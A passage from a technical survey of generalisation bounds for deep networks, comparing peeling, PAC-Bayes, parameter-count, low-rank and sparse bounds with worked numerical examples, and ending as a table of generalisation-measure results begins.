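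The guarantee also depends on measuring the first layer's distance from zero. It can fail if the limit applies to the Frobenius distance from a fixed reference matrix M. For any number m, Magen and Shamir construct a reference matrix with 2m rows and spectral norm 2√2·ε for which the class shatters m points at accuracy ε with a Frobenius distance of at most 1. M's output identifies the input, the change A − M outputs the same list of all m labels for every input, and a fixed Lipschitz function selects the right label. This is consistent with the 2017 theorem with reference matrices, which measures the distance by the larger (2,1) norm and keeps a factor of ln W. For one hidden layer with a smooth activation applied to each neuron separately, Magen and Shamir recover a guarantee with order 1/ε² examples that depends on the spectral norm of M but not on the width or the input dimension.

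### Peeling

A second way to prove norm-based bounds, called peeling, starts from the Rademacher complexity of the whole network and removes one layer at a time, without using covering numbers. Let f₁, …, f_L be upper bounds on the Frobenius norms of the layers of a ReLU network with one output, and let Q = f₁⋯f_L. As before, s₁, …, sₙ are random signs.

1. The last layer is a single row of length at most f_L. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the signed sum of the outputs is at most f_L times the length of the signed sum of the last hidden layer's activations.
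2. Let that hidden layer have weight rows a₁, …, a_W and inputs g(x₁), …, g(xₙ). Since the ReLU lets a positive factor pass through, the squared length of the signed sum is the total over all neurons j of ‖aⱼ‖² · ( s₁σ(⟨aⱼ/‖aⱼ‖, g(x₁)⟩) + ⋯ + sₙσ(⟨aⱼ/‖aⱼ‖, g(xₙ)⟩) )². The squared row lengths add up to at most f²_{L−1}, so the largest total comes from giving the whole budget to the one neuron with the largest bracket. The width disappears.
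3. A standard result, the contraction principle, removes the ReLU at the cost of a factor of 2. What remains is the same problem for a network with one layer fewer.

With only a limit on the spectral norm, step 2 would fail because all W neurons could have long weight vectors at once, and the bound would gain a factor of √W.

Repeating the steps gives a bound of order 2^L·Q·B/√n, which Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro published in 2015. Golowich and colleagues removed the exponential by peeling inside an exponential function. If Z is the largest signed sum over the class, Jensen's inequality gives, for any λ > 0,

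E[Z] ≤ (1/λ)·ln E[exp(λZ)] ≤ (1/λ)·( L·ln 2 + ln E[exp(λQ·‖s₁x₁ + ⋯ + sₙxₙ‖)] ).

The factors of 2 now add up inside the logarithm. The length of the signed sum of the inputs averages at most ‖X‖_F and concentrates around its average, so the last logarithm is at most λQ‖X‖_F + λ²Q²‖X‖_F²/2. Choosing the best λ and dividing by n gives

Rad ≤ ( √(2L·ln 2) + 1 ) · Q·‖X‖_F/n ≤ ( √(2L·ln 2) + 1 ) · Q·B/√n.

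The depth factor is 3.6 for five layers, compared with 2⁵ = 32 before, and 9.3 for fifty layers, compared with about 10¹⁵.

Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, improves the depth factor further by using both norms. Let R(d) be the product of the ratios ‖Aᵢ‖_σ/‖Aᵢ‖_F over the first d layers, with R(0) = 1. His bound is

Rad ≤ 15·Q·B/√n · √( R(0) + R(1) + ⋯ + R(L − 1) ).

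The improvement comes from the concentration step. The complexity varies less with the signs when the network's outputs are bounded more tightly, and the spectral norms bound them more tightly than the Frobenius norms do. Sellke therefore peels the network in blocks and uses the smaller variation at the start of each block. If every ratio is 1/2, the sum stays below 2 at any depth. If every matrix has rank one, all the ratios are 1, the sum is L and the bound does not improve. For identity layers of width 1,024, the sum is about 1.03, but because of the constant 15, Sellke's bound is smaller than the earlier one only beyond about 146 layers.

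Step 2 relies on the ReLU being homogeneous, so other activations need extra work. Vardi and colleagues note that the rescaled functions σ(vz)/v all have the same Lipschitz constant as σ, and take the worst case over all one-variable functions with that constant. This introduces a factor of order ln^1.5(n). Magen and Shamir repeat the argument through many layers, and the logarithmic factors multiply. Five layers give ln⁶(n), which is about 600,000 at n = 10,000.

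### PAC-Bayes

A third method bounds the error of a randomly perturbed network. PAC-Bayes analysis fixes a probability distribution over weights, the prior, before the data arrive. After training, it considers a second distribution, the posterior, centred on the trained weights. The price of this choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior. If both are Gaussian with variance σ² for every weight, and the prior is centred at zero, then

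KL = (sum of all squared weights)/(2σ²).

More noise therefore gives a smaller penalty, as long as it does not change the predictions much. If, with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes every class score by less than γ/4 at every allowed input, a standard result gives with probability at least 1 − δ

Pr[ wrong class ] ≤ (fraction of training margins at most γ) + 4·√( (KL + ln(6n/δ))/(n − 1) ).

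The left side is the error of the trained network without noise.

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2018) used this result to obtain a spectral bound. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin et al., 2026) restates the proof, which has the following main steps.

1. **Balance the layers.** Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network gives every matrix the same spectral norm β without changing the function.
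2. **Bound the effect of noise.** If Uᵢ is the noise added to layer i and ‖Uᵢ‖_σ ≤ β/L for every layer, the output changes by at most eB·β^(L−1)·(‖U₁‖_σ + ⋯ + ‖U_L‖_σ).
3. **Choose the noise.** The spectral norm of a W × W Gaussian noise matrix is at most of order σ√(W·ln(LW)) in every layer at once, with probability at least 1/2. The allowed σ is therefore of order γ/( B·L·β^(L−1)·√(W·ln(LW)) ).
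4. **Compute the penalty.** Substituting this σ into the KL formula gives a leading term of order

(B/(γ√n)) · P · L · √(W·ln(LW)) · √( ‖A₁‖_F²/‖A₁‖_σ² + ⋯ + ‖A_L‖_F²/‖A_L‖_σ² ),

where P is now the product of all the spectral norms. Because the prior cannot depend on the trained weights, the proof repeats this for a grid of values of β, which adds only a logarithmic term. The factor √W comes from the noise: a wide layer has more noisy entries, which together have a larger spectral norm, so each entry can tolerate less noise.

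Yi and colleagues let the noise differ between directions in weight space. For a vector u of all weight perturbations, they choose a sensitivity matrix S so that the length of Su is at least the largest change in any class score. The best posterior covariance they derive is σ²·(I + k·SᵀS)⁻¹, where k is proportional to the sum of squared weights divided by γ². This posterior has less noise in the directions to which the output is most sensitive. Different choices of S give bounds for fully connected, residual and convolutional networks.

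The gains depend on the choice of S. The simplest S treats all weights within a layer alike. It gives a factor of W where the 2018 bound has √(W·ln(LW)), because it uses the Frobenius norm of the noise matrices, about σW, instead of their spectral norm. For five layers of width 1,024, the new factor is about 11 times larger. A low-rank S replaces the width with the number of classes K, which would reduce the factor to √K. But that proof uses a first-order approximation of the change in output. It also takes the sensitive directions from the network's derivatives at one input, although the condition must hold at every input and the sensitive directions may differ between inputs. The low-rank bound therefore needs further justification.

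### Comparing the norms

Leaving out constants, logarithms and the common factor B/(γ√n), the leading factors of the three bounds are:

- **(2,1) form**, from the layer-by-layer covering proof: R_A.
- **PAC-Bayes form**: P·L·√W·√( sum of ‖Aᵢ‖_F²/‖Aᵢ‖_σ² over the layers ).
- **Frobenius form**, from peeling: √L·Q.

The table gives their values for five 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, each with spectral norm 1.

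| Every layer | (2,1) form | PAC-Bayes form | Frobenius form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity matrix | 11,400 | 11,400 | 75 million |
| All entries equal to 1/1,024 (rank one) | 358 | 358 | 2.2 |
| One row of length 1, zeros elsewhere (rank one) | 11.2 | 358 | 2.2 |

If B = γ = 1, the leading term falls below 1 once n exceeds the square of the factor. For identity matrices, this requires about 130 million examples with the (2,1) or PAC-Bayes form and 5.6 × 10¹⁵ with the Frobenius form. For matrices with equal entries, it requires 128,000 examples with the (2,1) or PAC-Bayes form and 5 with the Frobenius form.

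The order reverses because the bounds combine the layers differently. Let q be the ratio of a layer's Frobenius norm to its spectral norm, which is 1 for a rank-one matrix and √W = 32 for the identity. The Frobenius form multiplies the ratios of all the layers, so it contains q⁵. The other two forms add up the layers' ratios, so q enters only once, but they also contain a factor of √W even when q = 1. For equal layers with rows of equal length, the factors are √L·q^L and L^1.5·√W·q, and the Frobenius form is smaller when

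q^(L−1) < L·√W.

With five layers of width 1,024, this requires q below about 3.6, so the squared Frobenius norm must be less than 12.6 times the squared spectral norm. With twenty layers, it must be less than about twice the squared spectral norm. Deep networks therefore benefit from the Frobenius form only if almost every layer is close to rank one.

The last row of the table separates the (2,1) and PAC-Bayes forms. The (2,1) norm of a layer's transpose is at most √W times the layer's Frobenius norm, with equality only when all the rows have the same Euclidean norm, so the PAC-Bayes factor is never smaller than the (2,1) factor. Golowich and colleagues attribute this observation to the 2017 paper.

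The peeling theorem covers networks with one output, so strictly the last matrix should be a single row. Keeping one row of the last identity matrix lowers the Frobenius factor to 2.3 million and the (2,1) factor to about 8,200, but the order stays the same.

Unlike these norms, the path norm distinguishes the identity from other orthogonal matrices whose entries are spread out. For each route from a first-layer neuron to the output, it multiplies the absolute values of the weights along the route by the length of that neuron's incoming weight vector, then adds up all the routes. The single-output identity network has path norm 1. If we replace each identity matrix with an orthogonal matrix whose entries are all ±1/32, the spectral, Frobenius and (2,1) norms stay the same, but the path norm becomes 32⁴, about a million. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) bounds the Rademacher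 complexity of ReLU networks by a constant times the path norm times √((L + ln d)/n), where d is the input dimension. The path norm is at most the product of the Frobenius norms, so this bound is at most slightly worse than the one from peeling, and it can be millions of times smaller.

Their proof also peels layers inside an exponential, and it covers activations that are not homogeneous, such as the GELU. Rescaling a GELU's input changes the function's shape, so the proof approximates the continuous range of scales with a finite list. For activations with Lipschitz constant 1, the bound still grows only as √L, up to logarithms. The GELU's constant of about 1.13 compounds across layers, contributing a factor of at most 1.6 for five layers but about 400 for fifty.

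## Norm bounds, parameter counts and bounds between them

The bounds so far depend mainly on the norms of a network's weights, and the number of weights enters through a logarithm or through the way the norms grow with width. Another family of bounds depends mainly on the number of weights, with the norms appearing only inside a logarithm. Recent papers combine the two approaches by counting the parameters in the large part of each weight matrix and bounding the rest by its norm.

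### A grid over the weights

Let D be the number of weights in the network, s₁, …, s_L the upper bounds on the layers' spectral norms, and P = s₁⋯s_L their product. The activations have Lipschitz constant 1 and map zero to zero. We cover this class of networks by covering their weights.

1. **One layer.** Replace Aᵢ with a matrix Âᵢ that also respects the limit sᵢ and lies within spectral-norm distance ηᵢ of Aᵢ. The layers below produce an input of length at most B·s₁⋯sᵢ₋₁, and the layers above stretch the error by at most sᵢ₊₁⋯s_L. The scores therefore change by at most ηᵢ·B·P/sᵢ.
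2. **All layers.** Replace the layers one at a time and add up the changes. With ηᵢ = u·sᵢ, the total is at most u·L·B·P. An accuracy of ε requires u = ε/(LBP).
3. **Counting.** The volume comparison that covers a Euclidean ball works for any norm. If layer i has Dᵢ weights, at most (1 + 2/u)^(Dᵢ) matrices cover its spectral-norm ball.

Multiplying the sizes of the layers' covers gives

ln N(ε) ≤ D · ln(1 + 2LBP/ε)

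in sup-norm over the whole domain. If every spectral norm in a five-layer network doubles, P grows by a factor of 32. The norm-based entropy bound of Bartlett and colleagues then grows by a factor of up to 1,024, but this one grows by at most 3.5·D.

The entropy has the form D·ln(1/ε), so the entropy integral gives a gap of order √(D·ln(LBP/γ)/n). Since ln P is at most L times the logarithm of the largest spectral norm, the gap is at most of order

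√(L·D/n),

up to logarithms of the width, the input norm, the margin and the largest single spectral norm.

Long and Sedghi (2019), in *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks*, prove a bound of this kind in terms of distance from initialisation. Their initial matrices have spectral norm 1, and β is the sum over the layers of the spectral norm of the change in the weights. Then P ≤ (1 + β/L)^L ≤ e^β, so ln P ≤ β. For inputs of length at most 1, a loss with slope at most λ and β ≥ 5, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ

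gap ≤ C · √( (D·(β + ln λ) + ln(1/δ))/n ),

where C is a constant. They also prove a bound with a 1/n term, D·(β + ln(λn))/n, for networks whose training loss is near zero.

Graf and colleagues derive a parameter-count bound without a grid by changing how they count the lists in Maurey's lemma. Each list consists of k draws from 2D simple pieces, where k is the squared norm of the data times the squared weight norm, divided by ε². There are at most (2D)^k such lists. The order of the draws does not matter, so a list is determined by how often each piece occurs, a number between 0 and k, and there are also at most (k + 1)^(2D) lists. The entropy is therefore at most the smaller of k·ln(2D), which is a norm bound, and 2D·ln(k + 1), which is a parameter-count bound. Which one is smaller depends on whether k is larger or smaller than 2D.

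### The factor L and VC dimension

Bartlett, Harvey, Liaw and Mehrabian proved upper and lower bounds on the VC dimension of ReLU networks that are also of order L·D and differ only by logarithmic factors. These bounds place no limit on the size of the weights. Ledent and colleagues point out that a parameter-counting bound agrees with the lower bounds only if it keeps the factor L. Some papers drop this factor by treating ln P as a negligible logarithm, although ln P can grow in proportion to depth.

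Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, show that a count of this size is also unavoidable for covering numbers. Their networks have width W, depth L, one output, inputs in the unit cube, and weights and biases of size at most m, where m ≥ 1. For every radius ε below 1/2, the entropy in base 2 is at most

30 · W²L · log₂( (W + 1)^L · m^L/ε ).

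When W and L are at least 60, the entropy is at least a smaller constant times the same expression. Since W²L is roughly the number of weights D and the logarithm contributes another factor of L, the entropy is of order L·D up to logarithmic factors.

The upper bound comes from rounding each weight to b binary places, which changes the output by at most L·(W + 1)^L·m^(L−1)·2^(−b). For five layers of width 1,024 and m = 1, keeping this expression below ε = 0.1 takes 56 binary places per weight. The lower bound uses piecewise linear functions of one variable. ReLU networks can realise all such functions with about W²L evenly spaced breakpoints, as long as the heights at the breakpoints are small. Each extra layer can then multiply the heights by up to about W/2, so the number of distinguishable heights at each breakpoint is exponential in L, and describing one height takes about L·log₂W bits.

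This lower bound depends on the output scale. A W × W matrix of ones has spectral norm W, so the outputs can grow exponentially with depth. If all spectral norms are at most 1, then ln P ≤ 0 and the grid argument gives √(D/n), without the factor L.

Networks stored on a computer form a finite class, because each weight occupies a fixed number of bits. With 16 bits per weight there are at most 2^(16D) networks of a given architecture, so the bound for finite classes applies with k = 2^(16D). Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, use this idea for Transformers that round every operation to a finite set of values. If some network in the class computes the target exactly, any network that fits the sample has error below ε once n exceeds (D·ln q + ln(1/δ))/ε, up to constants, where q is the number of values. They also show that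 fewer samples suffice for a learner that draws weights at random until the network fits the data. The leading term in the required sample size then scales with the width of the trained network times the width of the smaller network that defines the target, instead of the square of the trained network's width. This learner needs fewer samples because many settings of the large network's weights compute the same simple function. Ordinary training does not draw weights this way, but Henry and colleagues use the procedure to model its tendency to find simple solutions.

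### Five layers of width 1,024

Suppose a network has five 1,024 × 1,024 weight matrices and the sample has 60,000 examples, the size of the MNIST training set of handwritten digits. Then D is about 5.2 million, and

√(L·D/n) = √(5 · 5,242,880/60,000) ≈ 21.

If every matrix is the identity and the reference matrices are zero, the (2,1) form of the spectral bound has R_A ≈ 11,400 and gives R_A·B/(γ√n) ≈ 47·B/γ. Both values are vacuous, and the omitted constants make them larger. With B = P = γ = 1, the grid cover and the entropy integral together bound the Rademacher complexity by about 120, far above its maximum of 1/2. The finite-class bound has no hidden constants and bounds the gap by 22 for 16-bit weights.

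Long and Sedghi compare the bounds on a different example, where each matrix is the identity plus a matrix with entries ±1/√W and orthogonal rows. Each layer then has spectral norm 2 and is at spectral distance 1 from the identity, so β = L. For the network above, their bound again gives about 21, and the 2017 bound gives about 750·B/γ even with the identity as the reference.

The norm-based form is smaller when the weights are concentrated. Graf and colleagues compare 2Dᵢ for the layer with the most weights with L²c², where c is 4BP/γ times the largest ratio of a layer's (2,1) norm to its spectral norm. In the example, the norm-based form is smaller when that ratio times BP/γ is below about 72. The ratio is 1,024 for identity matrices and 1 for a matrix with a single nonzero row. In practice, the count-based form tends to be smaller. For a ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, trained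 on CIFAR-10 without constraints, they compute 880 for the count-based form and 10¹⁰ for the norm-based form, both far above 1.

A small distance from initialisation favours the norm-based bound. *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* objects that the parameter count stays large even when training hardly moves the weights, which is true of the logarithmic form above. But for β < 5, Long and Sedghi also prove a bound that adds the confidence term to a term of order βλ·√(D/n), which shrinks with β. The 2017 bound with the initial weights as reference is still at least as good, up to constants and logarithms. The (2,1) norm of a W × W matrix is at most W times its spectral norm, so the layers' (2,1) distances combine to at most √L·W·β = β·√D. If training changes only one row in each matrix, they combine to at most √L·β, which is 1,024 times smaller.

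The count also predicts the wrong trend as width increases. Long and Sedghi trained ten-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing numbers of channels, and the generalisation gap stayed almost flat as D grew. The distance from initialisation fell at the same time, which could offset the growth of D in their bound.

### Splitting a matrix at a threshold

A trained weight matrix often has a few large singular values and many small ones. A bound based on the number of weights counts the small singular values as much as the large ones, while in a norm bound the contribution of the large ones grows as 1/ε². Parametric interpolation covers these two parts of the matrix separately. Ledent and Alves developed it for matrix completion, the problem of filling in the missing entries of a matrix.

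A layer with m outputs and d inputs has a weight matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ ⋯. For 0 < p ≤ 2, let S_p = σ₁^p + σ₂^p + ⋯. Then S_p^(1/p) is the Schatten p quasi-norm, which equals the Frobenius norm at p = 2. As p approaches 0, S_p approaches the rank.

1. **Split.** Choose a threshold t. Let A₁ contain the singular values above t and A₂ the rest, so that A = A₁ + A₂.
2. **Count the large part.** Each singular value above t contributes more than t^p to S_p, so A₁ has rank at most S_p/t^p. A matrix of rank r has at most (m + d)·r free parameters, and the entropy of A₁ is of order (m + d)·S_p/t^p.
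3. **Bound the small part by its norm.** The squared Frobenius norm of A₂ is at most t²·min(m, d). Zhang's cover of linear functions, in sup-norm over the sample and the outputs, then gives entropy of order t²·min(m, d)·B²/ε².
4. **Balance.** Setting t^(p+2) = S_p·ε²/B² makes both parts at most (m + d)·S_p^(2/(p+2))·(B/ε)^(2p/(p+2)), up to logarithms.

At p = 0, the result is (m + d) times the rank. At p = 2, it is (m + d)·‖A‖_F·B/ε, the geometric mean of (m + d)² and the purely norm-based entropy ‖A‖_F²B²/ε². The entropy grows no faster than 1/ε as ε shrinks, so the entropy integral converges without a cut-off.

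For example, let m = d = 1,024, σᵢ = 1/i and B/ε = 1,000. A ratio this large is plausible inside a network because later layers amplify the errors of earlier ones.

| Treatment of the matrix | Entropy, without logarithms |
|---|---|
| Count everything | 2.1 million |
| Bound everything by its norm | 1.6 million |
| Count the 22 largest singular values, bound the rest | 89,000 |
| Schatten formula with p = 1 | 785,000 |

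The split reduces the entropy by a factor of about 18 relative to the better of the two pure methods. The Schatten formula loses much of this gain because it uses only S_p and the threshold t, so it has to cover the case where all the small singular values are as large as t.

### Low-rank weights

Ledent and colleagues apply the split to every layer and combine the covers as in the 2017 proof. Let rᵢ be S_p of layer i divided by ‖Aᵢ‖_σ^p, a soft version of the rank in which each singular value counts as (σ/σ₁)^p. For layers of width W and a common p, and with zero reference matrices, their bound on the gap is of order

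√(L/n) · (L/γ)^(p/(p+2)) · √( sum over layers of (BP)^(2p/(p+2)) · rᵢ^(2/(p+2)) · (2W)^((2p+2)/(p+2)) ),

up to logarithms and a term of order √(L³/n). The extra powers of W arise because the cover controls each output coordinate separately, while the next layer's spectral norm applies to the Euclidean length of the whole error. The guarantee holds for all values of p at once, so one can choose a separate p for each layer after training.

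For p = 0 and matrices of rank r, the leading term becomes L·√(2Wr/n), and the norms P and B/γ appear only in logarithms. In the five-layer example, this term is 2.9 for rank 10 and 0.92 for rank 1. At p = 2 the bound does not reduce to the 2017 bound, because some explicit dependence on the dimensions remains.

Unlike the purely norm-based bounds, this one usually works best with zero reference matrices, because subtracting a random initial matrix from a low-rank one generally leaves a full-rank matrix.

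Deep linear networks show why training might favour low rank. If a network computes A = B_L⋯B₁, the smallest possible sum of the squared Frobenius norms of its factors is L·S_p of A with p = 2/L. Each singular value σ is split evenly across the L factors and contributes L·σ^(2/L) to this sum. A singular value of 0.01 contributes 1% as much as a singular value of 1 when L = 2, but 63% as much when L = 20. Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, therefore acts almost like a penalty on rank in deep linear networks. For networks with activation functions, the theory mainly concerns the rank of the activations, while the bound requires low-rank weights. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Ledent and colleagues found that smaller networks and layers did not always have approximately low-rank weights. They describe their bounds as vacuous for large networks unless the bounds are aggressively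 optimised.

### Sparse weights

Nong and Ledent split each matrix by the size of its entries instead of its singular values. At most ‖A‖_p^p/t^p entries exceed a threshold t, where ‖A‖_p^p is the sum of |a|^p over the entries a and p lies between 0 and 1. They count these entries and cover the many small ones by norm. For width W and a common p, the bound is of order

√(L/n) · γ^(−p/(p+2)) · ( sum over layers of [ B·W^1.5·‖Aᵢ‖_p·P/‖Aᵢ‖_σ ]^(2p/(3p+2)) )^((3p+2)/(2p+4)),

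up to logarithms and a term of order L/√n. The last layer has a factor of W in place of W^1.5. As p approaches 0, the bound becomes √(L·D₀/n), where D₀ is the number of nonzero weights. A cover must also record which weights are nonzero, but that adds only a logarithmic factor. With 60,000 examples and five layers, this term falls below 1 if fewer than 12,000 of the 5.2 million weights are nonzero.

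The table compares the leading terms for the five-layer network with n = 60,000, B = γ = 1 and every spectral norm equal to 1. It uses the limit p = 0 for the rank-based and sparse bounds and omits constants and logarithms.

| Every layer | (2,1) form | All weights | Rank-based | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity matrix | 47 | 21 | 30 | 0.65 |
| All entries equal to 1/1,024 | 1.5 | 21 | 0.92 | 21 |
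| One row of length 1 with no zero entries, zeros elsewhere | 0.05 | 21 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

Identity matrices are sparse but have full rank, and matrices whose entries all equal the same nonzero number have rank one but no zeros. Nong and Ledent use similar examples to show that neither their bound nor the rank-based one is always better. The entries in the first column also grow in proportion to B/γ, while those in the other columns depend on it only logarithmically.

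Their experiments use networks with three convolutional and five fully connected layers, of width 400 to 1,000, trained on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on the sum of |a|^0.5. Both the sparse and the rank-based bounds were much smaller than the count of Graf and colleagues, and they grew more slowly with width. The comparison omits logarithmic factors. Because the penalty pushes weights towards zero, the results give little evidence of how sparse networks become under ordinary training. The bounds remain vacuous at realistic sizes.

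### Transformers

*Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* extends the singular-value split to a simplified Transformer with one attention head per layer and no residual connections. Each layer has three W × W matrices, for the attention weights, the values and the feedforward step. For inputs of T tokens, the gap is at most of order

√(ln(nT)/n) · sum over all matrices of S_p^(1/(p+2)) · C^(Lp/(p+2)) · L^(p/(p+2)) · W^((p+1)/(p+2)),

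where C depends on the spectral limits and the activation. The formula omits lower-order terms, and p may differ from matrix to matrix. If all matrices share the same p, a better division of the error among the layers gives the following leading factors, each of which one divides by √n.

| Limit on each matrix | New bound | Earlier bound with (2,1) norms |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm at most F (p = 2) | √F·C^(L/2)·L·W^(3/4) | F·C^L·L^1.5·√W |
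| Rank at most r (p = 0) | √(rLW) | C^L·L^1.5·√(rW) |
| Spectral norm only | √L·W | C^L·L^1.5·W |

With C = 2 and twelve layers, the rank-based factor is about 49,000 times smaller than the earlier one. The simplified formulas omit logarithms, probably including the logarithm of C^L, which is proportional to L. That would explain why they lack the extra √L that appears in the rank-based bound of Ledent and colleagues.

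The paper also computes the leading factors for BERT Miniatures, a set of small released Transformer language models. The new factors grow more slowly with depth and width than the (2,1) factors do. Optimising over p gave p = 0 for every matrix in every model, so the experiment covers only the rank-based case, not intermediate values of p. The optimum is p = 0 partly because each attention head has only 64 dimensions, which limits its matrices to rank 64. The feedforward matrices have slowly decaying singular values, but the depth and width factors that come with p > 0 outweighed any gain. The authors expect the full bounds to be vacuous at these sizes.

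### Loss augmentation

The product P appears in these bounds partly because it limits how large the activations can become. In a network with five layers of spectral norm 2 and unit inputs, the input to the last layer could have length 16, but on the actual data its length might never exceed 3. One cannot simply substitute 3 into the covering bound, because the function class must not depend on the sample and new inputs might produce larger activations.

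Wei and Ma introduced a way around this problem in 2019, by changing the loss. A simple version works as follows.

1. Choose a limit hᵢ for the length of the activations at each layer i.
2. Define a penalty for each layer that is 0 up to length hᵢ and rises linearly to 1 at length 2hᵢ.
3. Let the augmented loss be the largest of the ramp loss and all the penalties.

The augmented loss is never below the ramp loss, so its expectation bounds the test error. If every training activation stays within its limit hᵢ, the two losses agree on the sample. If any activation has norm above 2hᵢ, the augmented loss is 1 whatever the scores are, so the cover only has to be accurate on inputs whose activations all stay within 2hᵢ. A union bound over a grid of limits lets us choose the hᵢ after training and adds only a logarithmic term to the bound.

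The versions of Ledent and colleagues and of Nong and Ledent use the measured activation length in place of B and the spectral norms of the layers below layer i, but keep the norms of layer i and the layers above. In the example, the factor BP = 32 falls to 3 · 2 = 6 in the last layer's term and does not change in the first layer's. At p = 1, this lowers the factor in the last layer's term of the sum from 32^(2/3) ≈ 10 to 6^(2/3) ≈ 3.3, and at p = 0 it affects only logarithms. This fits the sparse-weight experiments, where the best values of p rose after augmentation. Wei and Ma replaced the norms of the layers above with measured quantities as well, but *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* notes that their method requires smooth activations, which excludes the ReLU. Nagarajan and Kolter's alternative avoids this requirement, but its bound grows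 when any neuron's input is close to zero.

### Counting a shared filter once

A convolutional layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has 36,864 weights. On a 32 × 32 image, the equivalent full matrix has 65,536 rows and columns, or about 4.3 billion entries. The grid has to cover only the 36,864 distinct weights, because they determine the entire matrix. The logarithm still contains the spectral norm of the full matrix, which determines how far the layer stretches its input. Long and Sedghi therefore obtain a bound that does not depend on the image size. In one of their examples, doubling the side of the image multiplies the leading term of the 2017 bound by about four and leaves theirs unchanged.

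Norm-based covers can also count each filter once, as Graf and colleagues do by applying Maurey's lemma to the filter weights. *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* instead treats every patch of every image as a separate input to the same linear function. With 1,024 patches per image, 10,000 images give about 10 million sample points. Zhang's sup-norm cover depends on the number of points only through a logarithm, so the extra points add about 6.9 to that logarithm. The relevant data norm is the largest norm of any patch, not of a whole image. Graf and colleagues observe that deeper networks lose part of this gain, because the Lipschitz constants bring back a factor for the spatial size of the later layers.

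The interpolating bounds use the filter matrix, which has one row per output channel and one column per weight in a patch. In the example it is 64 × 576. If its rank is 8, the layer's parameter count in the rank-based bound of Ledent and colleagues is (64 + 576) · 8 = 5,120, compared with 36,864 if every weight is counted.

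## How the bounds behave on trained networks

There are three tests of a generalisation bound on trained networks. The first is whether its value is below 1, which it must be to guarantee anything. The second is whether networks with smaller generalisation gaps get smaller bounds. The third is whether the bound falls as the sample size n grows, at about the same rate as the test error. A proof that the bound holds doesn't show that it passes any of these tests, since even 10¹⁰ is a correct upper bound on an error probability.

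The tests of a bound's value, its ranking of networks, and its trend with sample size are largely independent. Dividing a bound by a million can correct its value but doesn't change its ranking or trend. A bound that depends on the network only through its number of weights has the right trend for a fixed architecture, but gives the same value for a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels.

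### Numerical value

Spectral bounds are far above 1, which is too large to be informative. For a width of 1,024 and 60,000 examples, the constants and logarithms in the explicit 2017 lemma multiply ‖X‖_F · R_A/(γn) by about 6,040. For the bound to be below 1, that expression would have to be below 0.00017, but it was 47·B/γ in the earlier example with five identity layers. The norm-based value for a trained ResNet18 was also far above 1.

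Most experiments therefore drop the constants and logarithms and test only whether the remaining expression ranks networks in the same order as their generalisation gaps and follows the same trends. Researchers call this expression a generalisation measure. It still depends on the norms, the margin and sometimes the sample size n, but it is no longer a guaranteed bound on the gap.

### True and random labels

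Bartlett and colleagues ran the first such test of their bound in 2017. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, with true and with random labels. They used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with step size 0.01 and no weight decay, batch normalisation or other regularisation.

On CIFAR-10, the distribution of raw margins over the training set looked similar for networks trained on true and random labels, although only the network trained on true labels can do better than chance on new images. Bartlett and colleagues then divided each margin by ‖X‖_F · R_A/n. If γ is set to the margin at some percentile, the leading term of the bound is 1 divided by the normalised margin at that percentile, so larger normalised margins give a smaller bound.

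After this division, the two distributions separated, with smaller values for the random labels. Both networks were trained on the same images, so ‖X‖_F and n were identical and the separation must come from the spectral complexity R_A. The network trained on random labels needed a larger R_A to reach similar margins.

The other comparisons mostly matched the difficulty of the tasks:

- The normalised margins for MNIST were far larger than those for CIFAR-10.
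- Those for MNIST with random labels were slightly smaller than those for CIFAR-10 with random labels.
- CIFAR-100 looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. This agreement is only rough, since a network can learn something about the true labels of CIFAR-100 and nothing about random ones.
- Weight decay produced no visible improvement in the margins, in line with its small effect on test error.

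Bartlett and colleagues also found that the product of spectral norms kept growing during training after the gap between training and test error had levelled off. Dividing the product by the margin removed this growth, and the distribution of normalised margins stabilised even though the weights did not.

The figures use the sum of absolute weights in place of the (2,1) norm, but Bartlett and colleagues report that this made a negligible difference. More seriously, the plots rescale the Lipschitz constants to line up with the error curves, so they show that the two are correlated but not how large the constants are. The experiments also used one architecture and did not vary the sample size. They are evidence that R_A correctly ranks tasks of different difficulty, which is a narrower result than ranking different networks on the same task.

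### Ranking thousands of networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested how well generalisation measures rank networks trained on the same task. They tried three values for each of seven training choices: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. This gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Repeated runs and a second data set, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), brought the total above 10,000. They stopped training at a fixed cross-entropy loss of 0.01, because otherwise the training loss would help to predict the generalisation gap.

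"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" scored about 40 measures with Kendall's τ. Each pair of networks scores +1 if the network with the larger measure also has the larger generalization gap and −1 if it has the smaller one, and τ is the average over all pairs. A measure that ranks the networks in the same order as their gaps has τ = 1, and one unrelated to the gap has τ near 0.

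A measure can have a high τ by tracking a single training choice. A hypothetical measure that depends only on network depth would reach τ = 0.362 in these experiments. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed Ψ, for which they calculated τ within groups of networks that differ in only one training choice, averaged over the groups for that choice, and then averaged over the seven choices. The depth-only measure has Ψ = 0.11.

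The table gives results for CIFAR-10. The last two columns show the average τ when only depth or only batch size varies.

| Measure | τ | Ψ | Depth only | Batch size only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
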